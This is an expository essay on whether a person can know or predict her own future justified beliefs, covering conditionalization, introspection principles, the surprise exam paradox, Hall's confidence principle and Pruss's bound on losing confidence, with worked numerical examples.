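# Knowing One's Own Future Justified Beliefs, and What Self-Prediction Means for Planning

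## What it would take to know one's future justified beliefs

Most plans rely on beliefs that the planner does not yet hold. Epistemologists, logicians, probability theorists and designers of planning programs have all studied how far a planner can know in advance what those beliefs will be and whether she will be justified in holding them. Suppose a traveller reaches an unfamiliar station at 9:20 for a train at 9:40. She does not know the platform, so she plans to read the departure board in the hall and then walk to the platform it shows. Until she reads the board, she has no belief of the form "my train leaves from platform 7". She needs such a belief to carry out the second half of the plan, so she has to count on having it when the time comes.

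Levesque (1996), in *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?*, made this requirement explicit for robots whose actions include sensing. He defined the planning task as finding a program that the robot would know at the outset will achieve the goal. The traveller must likewise know at the outset that following her plan will put her on the right platform whatever the board shows, though she need not yet know which platform that is.

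A traveller who plans to act on what she reads on a departure board needs to consider three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what she will believe after reading the board. She cannot name the belief now, but she can say that it will match the number displayed. The second is whether that belief will be justified. If she expects to be half asleep by then, she may predict accurately that she will form a belief and still doubt that it will be worth acting on. The third is whether a belief she is justified in holding now, such as that the train is running today, will still be justified in ten minutes. The philosopher Ned Hall stated a "confidence principle" on which anyone justified in believing something is also justified in believing that they will remain so. The surprise exam is the classic problem for this principle.

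Justification requires less than knowledge, because a justified belief can be false. Suppose a fault overnight has left yesterday's platforms on the station's board and nobody has noticed. The traveller who reads "7" has, on most accounts, a justified belief but not knowledge. To predict what she will know, she must therefore predict whether the board will be working properly, as well as what reasons she will have.

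*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) describes a simple full-belief model in which a person either believes a claim or doubts it. A credence, by contrast, is a degree of belief between 0 (certainty that the claim is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). Credences obey the rules of probability. None is negative, a necessary truth gets 1, and if two claims exclude each other, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each. To convert credences into full beliefs, one can set a threshold, say 0.9, and count a person as having a justified belief when her justified credence reaches it.

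### Averaging over what one might come to think

The standard rule for changing credences is conditionalization. On learning E, and nothing stronger, one moves to the credence one already had conditional on E:

Cr_E(A) = Cr(A | E) = Cr(A & E) / Cr(E).

Now suppose that the things a person might learn form a list E₁, …, Eₙ of which exactly one is true (the board shows platform 1, or platform 2, and so on). Suppose too that she is sure she will learn the true one and conditionalize on it. Then

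Cr(A) = Cr(A & E₁) + … + Cr(A & Eₙ)
= Cr(E₁) · Cr(A | E₁) + … + Cr(Eₙ) · Cr(A | Eₙ).

The first line is the addition rule and the second is the definition of conditional credence. Each Cr(A | Eᵢ) is the credence in A that she will have if she learns Eᵢ, and Cr(Eᵢ) is how likely she now thinks that is. Her present credence is therefore the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely each is, which is the expectation principle.

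For example, a patient has a credence of 0.30 that she has an infection, and she is about to take a test that comes out positive for 90% of people who have it and 20% of people who do not. Her credence in a positive result is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.41. Infected people account for 0.27 of that 0.41, so a positive result will raise her credence that she is infected to about 0.66. A negative result has probability 0.59 and will lower it to 0.03 / 0.59, or about 0.05. The average of these two possible credences, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.41 × 0.66 + 0.59 × 0.05, which equals her current credence of 0.30.

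The patient already knows that she will have one of two credences tomorrow, and she cannot expect the test to raise or lower her credence on average. With the threshold for justified belief at 0.9, she is not now justified in believing that she is free of the infection, because her credence in that is only 0.70. There is a 59% chance that it will rise to 0.95 tomorrow, which would justify the belief. No result will justify her in believing that she is infected, since even the worst result would leave her credence in that at 0.66. If she plans to start treatment once she has a justified belief that she is infected, she can work out today that this test will never lead her to start.

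The usual argument for updating by this rule rather than another is a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the person who takes them but together lose her money whatever happens. Suppose the patient's credence in infection conditional on a positive result is 0.66, but she would actually move to 0.80 after seeing one. Before the test, a bookmaker pays her 66 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if she is infected, on terms that cancel the sale if the result is negative. After a positive result, he sells the ticket back to her for 80 cents, so she loses 14 cents whether or not she is infected. A side bet on the test result, fair by her own odds, spreads the loss so that she ends up about 6 cents poorer whether the result is positive or negative. In Briggs's general version, the sure loss is d(r − n), where n is the conditional credence, r the credence she actually moves to and d her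 credence in the evidence. If r is lower than n, the bookmaker takes the other side of each bet. The argument assumes that the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another and cover all the cases, and that she cannot mistake which one she has received.

The derivation of the expectation principle also requires her to be sure that she will update by the rule. Briggs credits Weisberg (2007), in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge*, with diagnosing what goes wrong without this condition. Bas van Fraassen had argued from conditionalization to his own Reflection principle, a stricter relative of the expectation principle. It says that one's credence in a claim, given that one's future credence in it will be r, should be r. According to Weisberg, van Fraassen confused the opinions a person might actually arrive at with the opinions she thinks she might arrive at. Someone can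 be a flawless conditionalizer and suspect that she is not. Her guesses about her future credences then need not average out to her present one, even though the credences she would actually reach do.

Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, approaches the connection from the opposite direction. He starts with a shift from a prior credence function to a set of posteriors and asks when a model of conditioning can represent it. He finds that one can if and only if a general form of Reflection links the prior to the posteriors.

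### Introspection at a single moment

To rely on a later belief as a justified one, a person needs some way of telling which of her beliefs are justified or amount to knowledge. The most familiar principles about this concern only a single moment. Here Kp means "she knows that p" and Jp means "she is justified in believing that p".

The KK principle, or positive introspection for knowledge, is Kp → KKp. The traveller knows from her ticket that the train leaves at 9:40, so by KK she also knows, or is in a position to know, that she knows it. The counterpart for justification, JJ, is Jp → JJp. In the threshold sense of justification, if her justified credence in p is at least 0.9, her justified credence that this is so is also at least 0.9.

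Negative introspection is the principle that if someone does not know something, she knows that she does not know it (¬Kp → K¬Kp). The traveller, for example, plans to read the board because she knows that she does not know the platform.

Negative introspection, the principle that anyone who does not know p knows that she does not know it, fails as a general rule, and *Dynamic Introspection* (Cohen 2021) gives a short argument for why. Nobody can know a falsehood, so if p is false, she does not know p, and by negative introspection she knows that she does not know it. She would then know, of each of her false beliefs, that it was not knowledge. But suppose the traveller is sure that her train uses platform 4 because she misremembers it from last week. She does not know the platform, but she has no idea that she doesn't, so she does not check the board. According to Cohen, no contemporary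 view in epistemology accepts the principle without restriction. The argument does not carry over to justification, however, because it relies on the fact that whatever is known is true, and a false belief can be justified.

KK is harder to settle. Jaakko Hintikka, who developed one of the first modal logics of knowledge in 1962, defended it for a very demanding concept of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs his argument. Evidence for p is conclusive if, once a person has it, no further inquiry can give her reason to stop believing p. If her evidence leaves open that she does not know p, further inquiry could in principle reveal that she does not, and this would be a reason to stop believing p. So such evidence is not conclusive, and anyone whose knowledge rests on conclusive evidence can know that she knows.

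Knowledge of this kind would also settle whether a belief will stay justified, because nothing the traveller found out later could count against it. But people have very little of it, since even one loudspeaker announcement could give her reason to doubt the time printed on her ticket. Hintikka conceded that this concept of knowledge might be far from the everyday one, and he thought its standards looked unrealistically high.

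For less demanding kinds of knowledge, the dispute follows the wider one between internalists and externalists. Internalists hold that a person can tell by introspection and reflection whether her belief meets the conditions for knowledge other than truth. Externalists deny this. Reliabilists, for instance, hold that the belief must come from a reliable process, and whether a process is reliable has to be investigated empirically. Internalists naturally accept KK and externalists naturally reject it, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that neither has to. The same division bears on JJ, because if justification depends on facts that reflection cannot reach, a person can have it without being able to tell.

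Cohen distinguishes two readings of KK, which somewhat weakens the standard objections. On the first, KK credits people with an ability to move from knowledge to knowledge of knowledge, which does seem too much to ask of a dog or a small child. On the second, "she knows" and "she knows that she knows" describe the same state, much as taking the absolute value of a number twice gives the same result as taking it once, so no further step is needed. Defenders of KK remain a minority, by Cohen's own count.

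### Introspection across a learning event

None of this yet connects what the traveller knows before seeing the board with what the traveller knows afterwards. Cohen calls this connection dynamic introspection, which means knowing how new experience will change one's knowledge and how one came by the knowledge one has. Expressing it requires one more symbol, !φ, for learning φ. The formula [!φ]ψ means that ψ holds as a result of learning φ, and ⟨!φ⟩ψ means that learning φ is possible in the actual situation and that ψ then holds.

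Perfect recall is the principle

K[!φ]ψ → [!φ]Kψ.

If the traveller has perfect recall and knows now that something will hold after a learning event, she will still know it after the event. She knows that her train is the one to Basel, so she knows that once she has read "Basel, 7", platform 7 will be the right one. With perfect recall, she still knows this after reading the board. If the crowd has made her forget her destination, the principle fails and reading the board doesn't help her. In one of Cohen's examples, a person looks at a clock and then forgets looking but remembers the time, so she knows what time it is but not how she knows it.

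The principle can also fail when nothing is forgotten. Lois Lane knows that any day on which she sees Superman is special. She sees Clark Kent, who is Superman, but does not know that the day is special because she cannot tell that she has seen Superman.

No miracles runs in the other direction:

⟨!φ⟩Kψ → K[!φ]ψ.

If she knows something after a learning event, she knew beforehand that it would hold if that event occurred. When a friend promises to read out the platform number and the traveller knows that he will get it right, she knows before he speaks that what he reads out will be correct, and afterwards she knows the platform. The principle looks harmless here. Cohen shows what it costs with a visitor called Ann, who looks up at a tower clock in a foreign village. The clock points to 12:00 and works perfectly, but Ann does not know that it works. Before looking she cannot rule out any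 of these situations:

- it is noon and the clock works;
- it is noon and the clock is broken;
- it is not noon and the clock is broken.

Many externalists would say that Ann learns the time by looking at the clock if it works, and learns nothing if it is broken. Since it works, she comes to know that it is noon. But she could not have known beforehand that if the clock pointed to noon, it would be noon, because for all she knew it was broken and showing the wrong time. On this view, then, the no miracles principle fails. A sceptic who keeps the principle would argue that since Ann did not know the clock was reliable, she cannot have learned the time by looking at it. Cohen rejects the principle because the sceptic's reasoning would also rule out most of what we know through the senses.

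Rejecting no miracles allows someone to gain knowledge later, but it does not give her the knowledge she needs to plan. Suppose we replace the clock with a departure board that works, though the traveller has no idea whether it does. On the externalist view, she will read the board at 9:25, know her platform and catch her train. But she could not have known at 9:20 that this would happen, and Levesque requires a planner to know this at the outset. In practice, she relies on a high credence that station boards work.

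No principle about single moments, however strong, could fill the gap, because such principles are logically independent of principles about how knowledge changes over time, as Cohen notes. In Cohen's model, Ann has full positive and negative introspection both before and after she looks, yet no miracles fails. Conversely, perfect recall and no miracles both hold in public announcement logic, a standard logic in which every learning event openly conveys a true sentence, even for agents who lack KK. KK relates what a person knows to what she knows about her knowledge within one state of mind, and it doesn't restrict which state a given experience leads to. A person could know everything about her own mind at nine o'clock, and again at ten, and still have no idea at nine what her state of mind at ten would be.

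Conditionalization presupposes both dynamic principles, at least for certainty. Cohen splits the rule into two conditionals. If learning E makes a person certain of H, then her earlier credence in H given E was already 1, which roughly corresponds to no miracles. If her earlier credence in H given E was 1, then learning E will make her certain of H, which roughly corresponds to perfect recall. The match is only rough because conditionalization relates a later credence to an earlier conditional credence, not to earlier knowledge about the event. Still, it explains why the averaging worked for the patient and her test, because the example assumed that she knew exactly how each result would change her beliefs.

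### How a forecast of one's own justification fails

The least troubling way to lose a justified belief is to get new evidence. Suppose the traveller has a justified credence of 0.92 that her train is on time, which is enough for a justified belief at the 0.9 threshold. She is about to check the live running information, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that it will raise her credence to 0.97 and a 20% chance that it will lower it to 0.72. The weighted average is 0.92, as the expectation principle requires. Yet there is a 20% chance that she will soon lose the belief, through no fault of her own.

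The traveller's later beliefs may be impaired, for example if she takes a strong sleeping pill or expects to forget by evening what she saw at noon. Briggs collects several cases of this kind, in which a person can foresee a later credence but has good reason not to adopt it now. The expectation principle does not apply to these cases, because its derivation assumes that the person is sure she will conditionalize.

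The remaining cause is being unable to tell what one has learned. A person may reason flawlessly and forget nothing, yet, like Ann under the clock, be unable to say which of several things an experience has taught her. Cohen calls such learning events opaque. *Updating for Externalists* describes someone who glances at a clock and learns only that its hand lies somewhere in an interval. It argues that, given an assumption about what she would learn if the hand were at the interval's end, this case conflicts with positive introspection for evidence, the rule that if a person has a piece of evidence, her evidence also includes the fact that she has it.

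## The surprise exam and the belief that one will stay justified

In the surprise exam puzzle, a student runs into trouble predicting his own knowledge even though he forgets nothing and can always tell what he has learned, since all he learns each day is whether the exam took place. His teacher announces that there will be exactly one exam next week and that it will be a surprise, meaning that he will not know on the evening before it that it is coming. The student objects that this is impossible. If the exam were on Friday, he would know by Thursday evening, because Friday would be the only day left. With Friday ruled out, Thursday is the last possible day, and the same reasoning rules it out too. He works back to Monday in this way and concludes that there can be no surprise exam. The teacher gives the exam on Wednesday, and he is surprised.

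The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* traces this kind of backward elimination to German folktales of 1756. D. J. O'Connor, who opened the modern debate in 1948, sided with the student and thought that the teacher defeated her own plan by announcing it. In 1951, Michael Scriven pointed out that the teacher could still give a surprise exam. By the time Chow's *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox* appeared in 1998, philosophers and mathematicians had published nearly a hundred papers on the puzzle without agreeing on where the student's reasoning goes wrong.

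### The argument over two days

A two-day case is enough to show the structure of the puzzle. On Sunday, the teacher announces that there will be a surprise exam on Monday or Tuesday.

1. Suppose the exam is on Tuesday. On Monday evening the student will know that there was none on Monday.
2. On Monday evening he will still know that the announcement is true. *(This assumes that he will keep his knowledge.)*
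3. He will therefore know on Monday evening that the exam is on Tuesday, and it will not surprise him. That contradicts the announcement, so the exam is not on Tuesday.
4. On Sunday he knows everything that the first three steps rely on, so he knows on Sunday that the exam is not on Tuesday. *(This assumes he knows in advance that he will keep his knowledge.)*
5. Only Monday remains, so he knows on Sunday that the exam is on Monday, and it will not surprise him then either.

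Chow combines the two marked assumptions into one: the student knows on Sunday that on Monday evening he will know the announcement is true. He then proves that this assumption contradicts three ordinary rules about knowledge, which are that people know what follows from what they know, that they know the truths of logic, and that whatever they know is true. Chow thinks that showing this contradiction resolves the paradox and that saying which assumption is false is optional.

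Philosophers have defended three positions on what the student knows, and someone who wants to plan around his future knowledge has more need to choose among them. If the student never knows that the announcement is true, he has no knowledge to lose. If he knows it but may lose that knowledge, a plan that relies on it needs a fallback. If he will keep the knowledge but cannot know that he will, the plan may work, but he cannot tell in advance that it will, as with the traveller and the reliable departure board.

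### Whether the student knows the announcement

W. V. Quine replied in 1953 that the student has refuted only the supposition that he knows the announcement to be true, not the announcement itself. As Kim and Vasudevan explain in *How to Expect a Surprising Exam*, Quine's grounds are that a student who is prepared to dismiss the announcement as contradictory after a little reasoning can hardly have known it. Since he does not know it, an exam on any day, even the last, will surprise him.

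Quine's reply is most convincing when the week is reduced to a single day. The announcement then becomes "there will be an exam tomorrow and you do not know that there will". This can be true, but the student cannot know it, because knowing the first half would make the second half false. Roy Sorensen calls a truth of this kind a blindspot. Gerbrandy (2007), in *The surprise examination in dynamic epistemic logic*, connects the puzzle with the more general point that some sentences, contrary to what one would expect, are neither true nor believed by someone who has just learned them.

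Quine's reply is harder to accept when the week has five days. In a 1972 lecture, Saul Kripke objected that under normal conditions the student does know about the exam. Teachers often announce surprise exams and then give them, and nobody thinks the class has learned only that the teacher said so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that students learn about the exam from such an announcement the same way they learn which topics the course will cover or how the teacher will grade them. Anyone who denies that they know about the exam needs to explain how they can still know about the grading.

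Chow counts Robert Binkley among those who, like Quine, reject the assumption that the student comes to know the announcement. Binkley argued in 1968 that the student cannot even believe the announcement, though it may be true. To extend the argument from one day to several, he uses a retention principle, which says that the student goes on believing whatever he believes. A student who believed the announcement on Sunday would therefore still believe it on the eve of the last day. By then it would amount to "there will be an exam tomorrow and I do not believe that there will", which a clear-headed person cannot believe. The retention principle seems reasonable for most of what a careful person believes, such as that there was no exam on Monday, but it is much less reasonable for a claim about what he himself will fail to believe.

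Kripke rejected retention. On his account, the student knows the announcement at the start of the week, begins to doubt it as days pass without an exam, and finally no longer knows it. In *Surprise, surprise*, Murzi, Eichhorn and Mayr (2021) agree that he loses the knowledge but find this explanation weak, because a few uneventful days should not shake anyone's trust in a teacher known to be reliable. They think the loss has a logical cause. If the student still knew the announcement on Thursday evening, he would know that there will be an exam on Friday and that he does not know there will be one. This is the one-day blindspot again, so he cannot know the announcement then, however trustworthy the teacher is, although he could know it on Sunday.

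In terms of dynamic introspection, this case counts against perfect recall. On Sunday the student knows that the exam will surprise him, and he knows that this will remain true if Monday to Thursday pass without an exam. If they do, he no longer knows that the exam will surprise him, even though he has forgotten nothing and nobody has told him anything false.

Murzi and colleagues conclude from this that the surprise exam could be held even on Friday. On Thursday evening the student no longer knows the announcement, so he does not know that there will be an exam on Friday, and one would surprise him. They argue that he cannot give up only the part about surprise and still know that there will be an exam, because he learned both parts from the same teacher at the same moment and has no reason to trust one more than the other. That seems right as long as the teacher's word is all he has. If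 a school rule requires an exam every term, he has separate grounds for believing there will be an exam, and one on the last day will not surprise him.

### Rejecting KK

Other philosophers accept that the student knows the announcement and blame his assumption that he knows that he knows it. In the formal version by Murzi and colleagues, the student uses KK to infer from his knowledge of the announcement that he knows that he knows it. Step 4 follows from this and the retention principle, which he also knows.

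According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, eliminating the second-to-last day requires the pupils to know that the elimination of the last day works. Eliminating the day before that requires them to know that they know it, and each earlier day adds another layer. If a teacher kept asking "and do you know that you know that?", the pupils should eventually stop answering yes, because with each question they would be checking their answer against a higher standard. This explains fairly well why the student's argument seems strong for the last day, passable for the day before, and absurd by the tenth step.

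Timothy Williamson supports the diagnosis with a puzzle that involves no future knowledge. Some pupils glimpse a distant calendar on which the teacher has ringed the date of an exam. They can see that the ring is not very near the end of term, so they know that it is not on the last day. They also know that their eyesight is too poor to distinguish neighbouring dates, so that if the ring were on the second-to-last day, they would not know that it was not on the last. Given KK, they can conclude that it is not on the second-to-last day either, and they can repeat the reasoning until they have ruled out every date. Williamson thinks that the pupils in both puzzles make the same mistake, which is to use KK.

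Murzi and colleagues argue that rejecting KK does not fix the student's first error. He falsely concludes that a surprise exam on Friday is impossible before he uses KK at all, because he assumes that he will still know on Thursday that the announcement is true. Kripke had also thought that people who doubt KK exaggerate how hard it is to know that one knows something, at least when the source is a teacher whom everybody trusts.

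In a variant by Sorensen, which Chow describes, the paradox seems to arise without either retention or KK. Five students stand in a line, and each can see only the backs of those ahead of him. The teacher puts a gold star on one back and silver stars on the other four, and says that the student with the gold star must take an exam and will not know that he is the one until the line breaks up. Eric, at the rear, sees the other four backs. If he had the gold star, he would see four silver ones and know he had it, so the students rule him out, and then rule out everyone else in turn. No time passes, so nobody needs to retain anything. The argument needs the student at the front to know what those behind him know, which seems plausible without KK. The students may still be making a similar mistake, because they assume that each of them can know the announcement is true from his place in the line,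 but Eric could not know it if he had the gold star. On this view, a person who assumes that he will keep his knowledge is assuming that his later self can know whatever he knows now.

Pitcovski and Spectre, in *If You Don't Know That You Know, You Could Be Surprised*, accept that diagnosis of the original puzzle but construct another puzzle that the diagnosis does not fit. Everyone knows that school policy forbids an exam on the first day of term. The teacher announces that there will be exactly one exam, and that it will not fall on the day after any day that the students know, before term begins, to be exam-free. A student reasons forwards from her knowledge that the exam is not on day 1. She concludes that it is not on day 2, so it is not on day 3, and so on to the end of term. Yet if the teacher has picked day 60 at random, the announcement is true, because nobody can know in advance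 that the exam is not on day 59.

Only the student's state of mind before term begins matters here, so it is irrelevant whether she loses knowledge later. Given what she knows about day 1, the exam cannot be on day 2. But to rule out day 3, she must know that it is not on day 2, which requires her to know that she knows about day 1. Each further day requires another layer of knowing that she knows. Pitcovski and Spectre conclude that KK is false, but say explicitly that the original puzzle gives no reason to reject it. Their distinction between the roles of KK and retention seems sensible. Extended reasoning about what one knows at a single moment depends on KK, whereas looking ahead even one day depends on retaining knowledge, which insight into one's present knowledge cannot guarantee.

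### Hall's deeper puzzle

Ned Hall asked in 1999 whether the student is even *justified* in believing the announcement. Hall's confidence principle is that anyone who is justified in believing something is also justified in expecting to remain justified in believing it. This principle implies that the student is not justified in believing the announcement, although he seems to be, especially if the term is long.

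Suppose the term has N days. Jₙp means that on the evening before day n, the student is justified in believing p, and Eₙ means that the exam is on day n. The announcement, A, is now that there will be exactly one exam and that if it is on day n, the student will not be justified on the evening before in believing that it will be. The argument also assumes that he is justified in believing whatever follows from his justified beliefs taken together, that he will notice each day whether there was an exam, and that he can foresee both.

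1. Suppose he is justified at the outset in believing the announcement: J₁A.
2. By the confidence principle, he is justified in believing that he will still be justified in believing it on the evening before the last day.
3. He can now reason as follows. If the exam is on day N, then by the evening before I will have seen every other day pass without one. I will still be justified in believing that there is an exam, so I will be justified in believing that it is on day N. The announcement excludes this. He is therefore justified at the outset in believing that the exam is not on day N.
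4. The confidence principle applies to this new belief as well, so he is justified in believing that on the evening before day N − 1 he will still be justified in excluding day N. By the reasoning of step 3, he is justified in believing that the exam is not on day N − 1.
5. The same move removes every day down to day 2, which leaves him justified in believing that the exam is on day 1.
6. Applied to the present evening, the principle amounts to JJ, so he is justified in believing that he is justified in believing this. But then an exam on day 1 would not be a surprise. He is also justified in believing that it is not on day 1.

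Nobody is justified in believing a contradiction, so the supposition in step 1 must be false. The same argument applies to a term of a thousand days, with step 4 repeated more often, though hardly anyone would hesitate to believe the teacher in that case.

The argument never assumes that the student's beliefs are true, so Quine can no longer say that the student lacks knowledge but may still have a justified belief. Kim and Vasudevan show that the result does not depend on anything special about justification either. They call an attitude of acceptance dogmatic if anyone who accepts a claim also accepts that he will always accept it. They show that, on modest further assumptions, nobody can coherently take such an attitude to the announcement.

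Hall avoids the paradox by distinguishing the confidence principle from a slightly weaker one about justified degrees of belief. He takes justified belief in the threshold sense, gives up the confidence principle and keeps the weaker one. The student can then justifiably believe the announcement, provided the term is long enough. The expectation principle, which is of this weaker kind, allows a good chance that credence will fall slightly, and a small fall can be enough to take a belief below the threshold.

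He also charges the student with circular reasoning, even in the early steps of the argument that contain no logical mistake. Some made-up credences show how the circularity can arise. Suppose the student's credence that there will be no exam in a five-day week is 0.01. If his credence in a Friday exam is 0.19, then after four days without an exam it will rise to 0.19 / 0.20, or 0.95, and a Friday exam will not surprise him. If it starts at 0.01, it will rise only to 0.5, and a Friday exam will surprise him. So his argument that there can't be a Friday exam, because he would see it coming, works only if he already thinks a Friday exam is much more likely than no exam. And if the argument convinced him that a Friday exam was practically impossible, then on Thursday evening he would no longer expect an exam the next day, which contradicts the premise he began with.

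### Twenty days and a threshold of 0.9

To illustrate the gap between the two principles, suppose a term has 20 days. A school rule guarantees exactly one exam, the teacher picks the day by lot, and the student gives each day a credence of 1/20. The threshold for justified belief is 0.9. An exam on any of the first 19 days will surprise him, because even with two days left his credence that it is the next day will be only 0.5, but an exam on day 20 will not surprise him. His credence in the announcement is therefore 19/20, or 0.95, so he is justified in believing it.

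If r days remain and there has been no exam, his credence in the announcement will be (r − 1)/r. After a surprise exam, it will be 1.

| Days left, no exam yet | Chance, at the outset, of getting there | Credence in the announcement at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 |

His credence drops below the threshold if 11 days pass without an exam, leaving nine, and the chance of this is 0.45. His credence that he will remain justified throughout is therefore 0.55. He is now justified in believing that the exam will be a surprise, but he is not justified in believing that he will stay justified, and the confidence principle requires both. The expectation principle still holds. After 11 days he will have a credence of 1 with probability 0.55 and a credence of 8/9 with probability 0.45, and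 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 8/9 = 0.95, which is his current credence. The sum is the same for every row of the table.

Suppose he has decided to revise a little every evening because he expects no warning of the exam. He cannot assume that he will always be justified in expecting no warning. But he knows exactly what would end the justification, so he can plan today to reconsider if 11 days go by without an exam. Without the confidence principle, he can no longer treat today's justified belief as settled for the whole term.

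The threshold also breaks the student's argument in another place. For each day of the term, his credence that the exam will not be on that day is 0.95. By the 0.9 standard, he is justified in believing this of every day, even though he is certain that there will be an exam. This is Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents with 100 tickets, one of which must win. Kyburg concluded that someone can be justified in believing each of several claims without being justified in believing that they are all true together. Hall's puzzle relied on combining justified beliefs in this way at every step. Readers who think that justified beliefs must combine will see this as a serious drawback of the threshold account, and they will need some other reason to reject the confidence principle.

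The illustration makes the last day as likely as any other. Hall thought the student should give it a low probability. In a passage Kim and Vasudevan quote, he argues that a professor who waited until the last day would be playing a trick, since her announcement would come true only because the student could no longer trust it. He adds that the student has no reason to think her so devious. Kim and Vasudevan object that this argument works only if an honest person chooses the date, which could instead be set by tossing a weighted coin. In *To give a surprise exam, use game theory*, Sober (1998) compares teacher and students to players of matching pennies, where one player tries to match the other's coin and the other tries to avoid a match. He argues that the teacher should not give the last day a probability of zero. If she ruled it out, a student who could retrace her thinking would rule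 it out too and could then start eliminating earlier days.

A longer term helps up to a point. With 100 equally likely days, the student begins with a credence of 0.99 in the announcement, and the chance that it ever falls below 0.9 is 0.09. He is therefore justified in believing, with credence 0.91, that he will stay justified. There is a general limit on how probable such a loss of justification can be, whatever the belief is about. But his credence in this second belief will probably fall below 0.9 too. This happens if 11 days pass without an exam, leaving 89, and the chance of that is 0.89. So the student can justifiably expect to stay justified in believing the announcement, but he cannot justifiably expect that expectation to last.

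### Accepting the announcement with less than certainty

Kim and Vasudevan ask how strongly a student can believe the announcement, using a more demanding notion of surprise. They point out that nobody expects a fair coin to land heads, yet nobody is surprised when it does. An exam is surprising in their sense only if the student expects it *not* to take place that day, with a credence of at least some value α above one half. He accepts the announcement if his credence that he will receive such an exam is at least some value β, also above one half. Whether the announcement is true thus depends partly on the credences he adopts in response to it.

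They first prove that β cannot be 1. Whatever the value of α, no assignment of credences makes the student certain that he will get a surprise exam. The proof follows his own elimination argument. Conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, so a student who is certain of a surprise exam must remain certain of it on the supposition that all the days but the last have passed without one. On that supposition he would also be certain that the exam is on the last day, so it could not surprise him. He must therefore be certain now that the exam will come before the last day. The same reasoning then rules out the second-to-last day, and each earlier day in turn. The confidence principle is thus correct for certainties, at least for someone who is sure that he will conditionalize, and the elimination argument goes through. This may be why the principle seems so natural, since in ordinary talk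 people seldom distinguish believing something from being certain of it.

If certainty is not required, the student can accept the announcement. Suppose he spreads his credence evenly over N days and both α and β are 2/3. An exam on any day but the last two will then surprise him, so his credence in a surprise is (N − 2)/N, which reaches 2/3 when there are six days. With only one day, he cannot accept the announcement. With two, he can accept it only if his credence that there will be an exam at all is below 3/4. For example, he can accept it with α and β at 0.55 if his credences are 0.45 for the first day, 0.10 for the second and 0.45 for no exam.

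In general, Kim and Vasudevan prove, a pair of standards α and β is attainable if and only if

β ≤ 1 − α^N.

With both standards at 0.9, the class has to meet at least 22 times. With 20 days and α at 0.9, a student can coherently have a credence of at most about 0.88 in a surprise exam. Spreading credence evenly, as in the 20-day illustration, gives only 0.55, because under this definition only an exam in the first 11 days would count as a surprise. The student in that illustration could reach 0.95 because he counted an exam as a surprise whenever he was not justified in expecting it.

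The formula also explains why the announcement seems easier to believe when the term is longer. Because α^N shrinks with every added day, the student can apply stricter standards for both "surprise" and "accept". To reach the limit, he has to give an exam the same chance, 1 − α, on each day he reaches without one. With α at 0.9 and a term of 22 days, that means a 10% chance each morning and an initial credence of about 0.10 that there will be no exam. An exam would then surprise him on any day, including the last. If a school rule makes him certain that there will be an exam, one on the last day can't surprise him, and he needs a 23-day term to meet the same standards.

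## How sure one must be to expect to stay confident

Suppose a researcher about to run more trials of a new drug has a credence of 0.95 that it lowers blood pressure. If the drug works, each trial has an 80% chance of a positive result. If it does not, the chance is 10%. She counts as confident when her credence is at least 0.9. A negative result has probability 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.235, and it would lower her credence to 0.19 / 0.235, or about 0.81. She is therefore confident that the drug works, but she cannot be confident that she will still be confident of this after one trial.

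If her credence were 0.99, one negative result would leave it at about 0.96, and it would take two in a row to bring it below 0.9, to about 0.83. Pruss (2016), in *Being Sure and Being Confident That You Won't Lose Confidence*, found a limit on this kind of loss that holds for any inquiry at all. If her credence is r and the threshold for confidence is α, the probability that her credence will never drop below α is at least

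1 − (1 − r)/(1 − α).

With r at 0.95 and α at 0.9, this comes to 0.5. So the chance that her trials will ever make her lose her confidence is at most one half, however many she runs and however she designs them.

### Stopping at the first drop

The proof needs little more than the expectation principle, on which her present credence is the average of her possible future ones. Suppose she plans N trials and will write down a single number. If her credence ever falls below α, she stops the trials and writes down the credence she has just reached. If it never does, she writes down her credence after the last trial. This is a plan of inquiry like any other, so the average of the numbers she might write down is r. (The stopping rule must use only results she already has. The general theorem behind this step is Doob's optional sampling theorem.)

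Let d be the probability of a drop. The number she writes down is below α if there is a drop, and at most 1 if there is not. So

r ≤ d · α + (1 − d) · 1 = 1 − d(1 − α),

and therefore d ≤ (1 − r)/(1 − α). Since N does not appear in the result, it also holds for an inquiry that never ends.

The reason is that possible falls in credence must balance possible rises, and no credence can rise above 1. A researcher whose credence is 0.99 can gain at most 0.01, so she cannot think it likely that her credence will fall by 0.09 or more.

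To be confident of staying confident, she needs the chance of a drop to be no more than 1 − α. The limit guarantees this if

r ≥ 1 − (1 − α)².

Her doubt must be no larger than the square of the doubt the threshold allows. If confidence requires 0.9, she needs 0.99, and if it requires 0.99, she needs 0.9999.

The surprise exam with 100 equally likely days comes close to the limit. With the student's starting credence of 0.99, the chance of his ever dropping below 0.9 can be at most 0.01 / 0.10, or 0.10. The actual chance is 0.09, so he can be confident, but only barely, that his credence will stay at 0.9 or above.

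Pruss also shows that no lower starting credence is high enough for every inquiry. Suppose an assistant already knows whether the drug works. He tosses a coin weighted to land heads 10 times in 11, without letting the researcher see the result. He then tells her only whether the drug works *and* the coin landed heads. If he says yes, she becomes certain that the drug works. If he says no, either the drug does not work or the coin landed tails.

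With a starting credence of 0.98, she gives "yes" a probability of 0.98 × 10/11, or about 0.89. A "no" would lower her credence to about 0.82, so her credence that she will stay confident is about 0.89, just short of the 0.9 she needs. With a starting credence of 0.99, a "no" has a probability of exactly 0.10 and lowers her credence to exactly 0.9, so she stays confident whatever he says. For other thresholds, Pruss sets the coin's chance of heads at α/(1 − (1 − α)²), and the same method works against any starting credence that is too low.

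### Being sure, and being sure of staying sure

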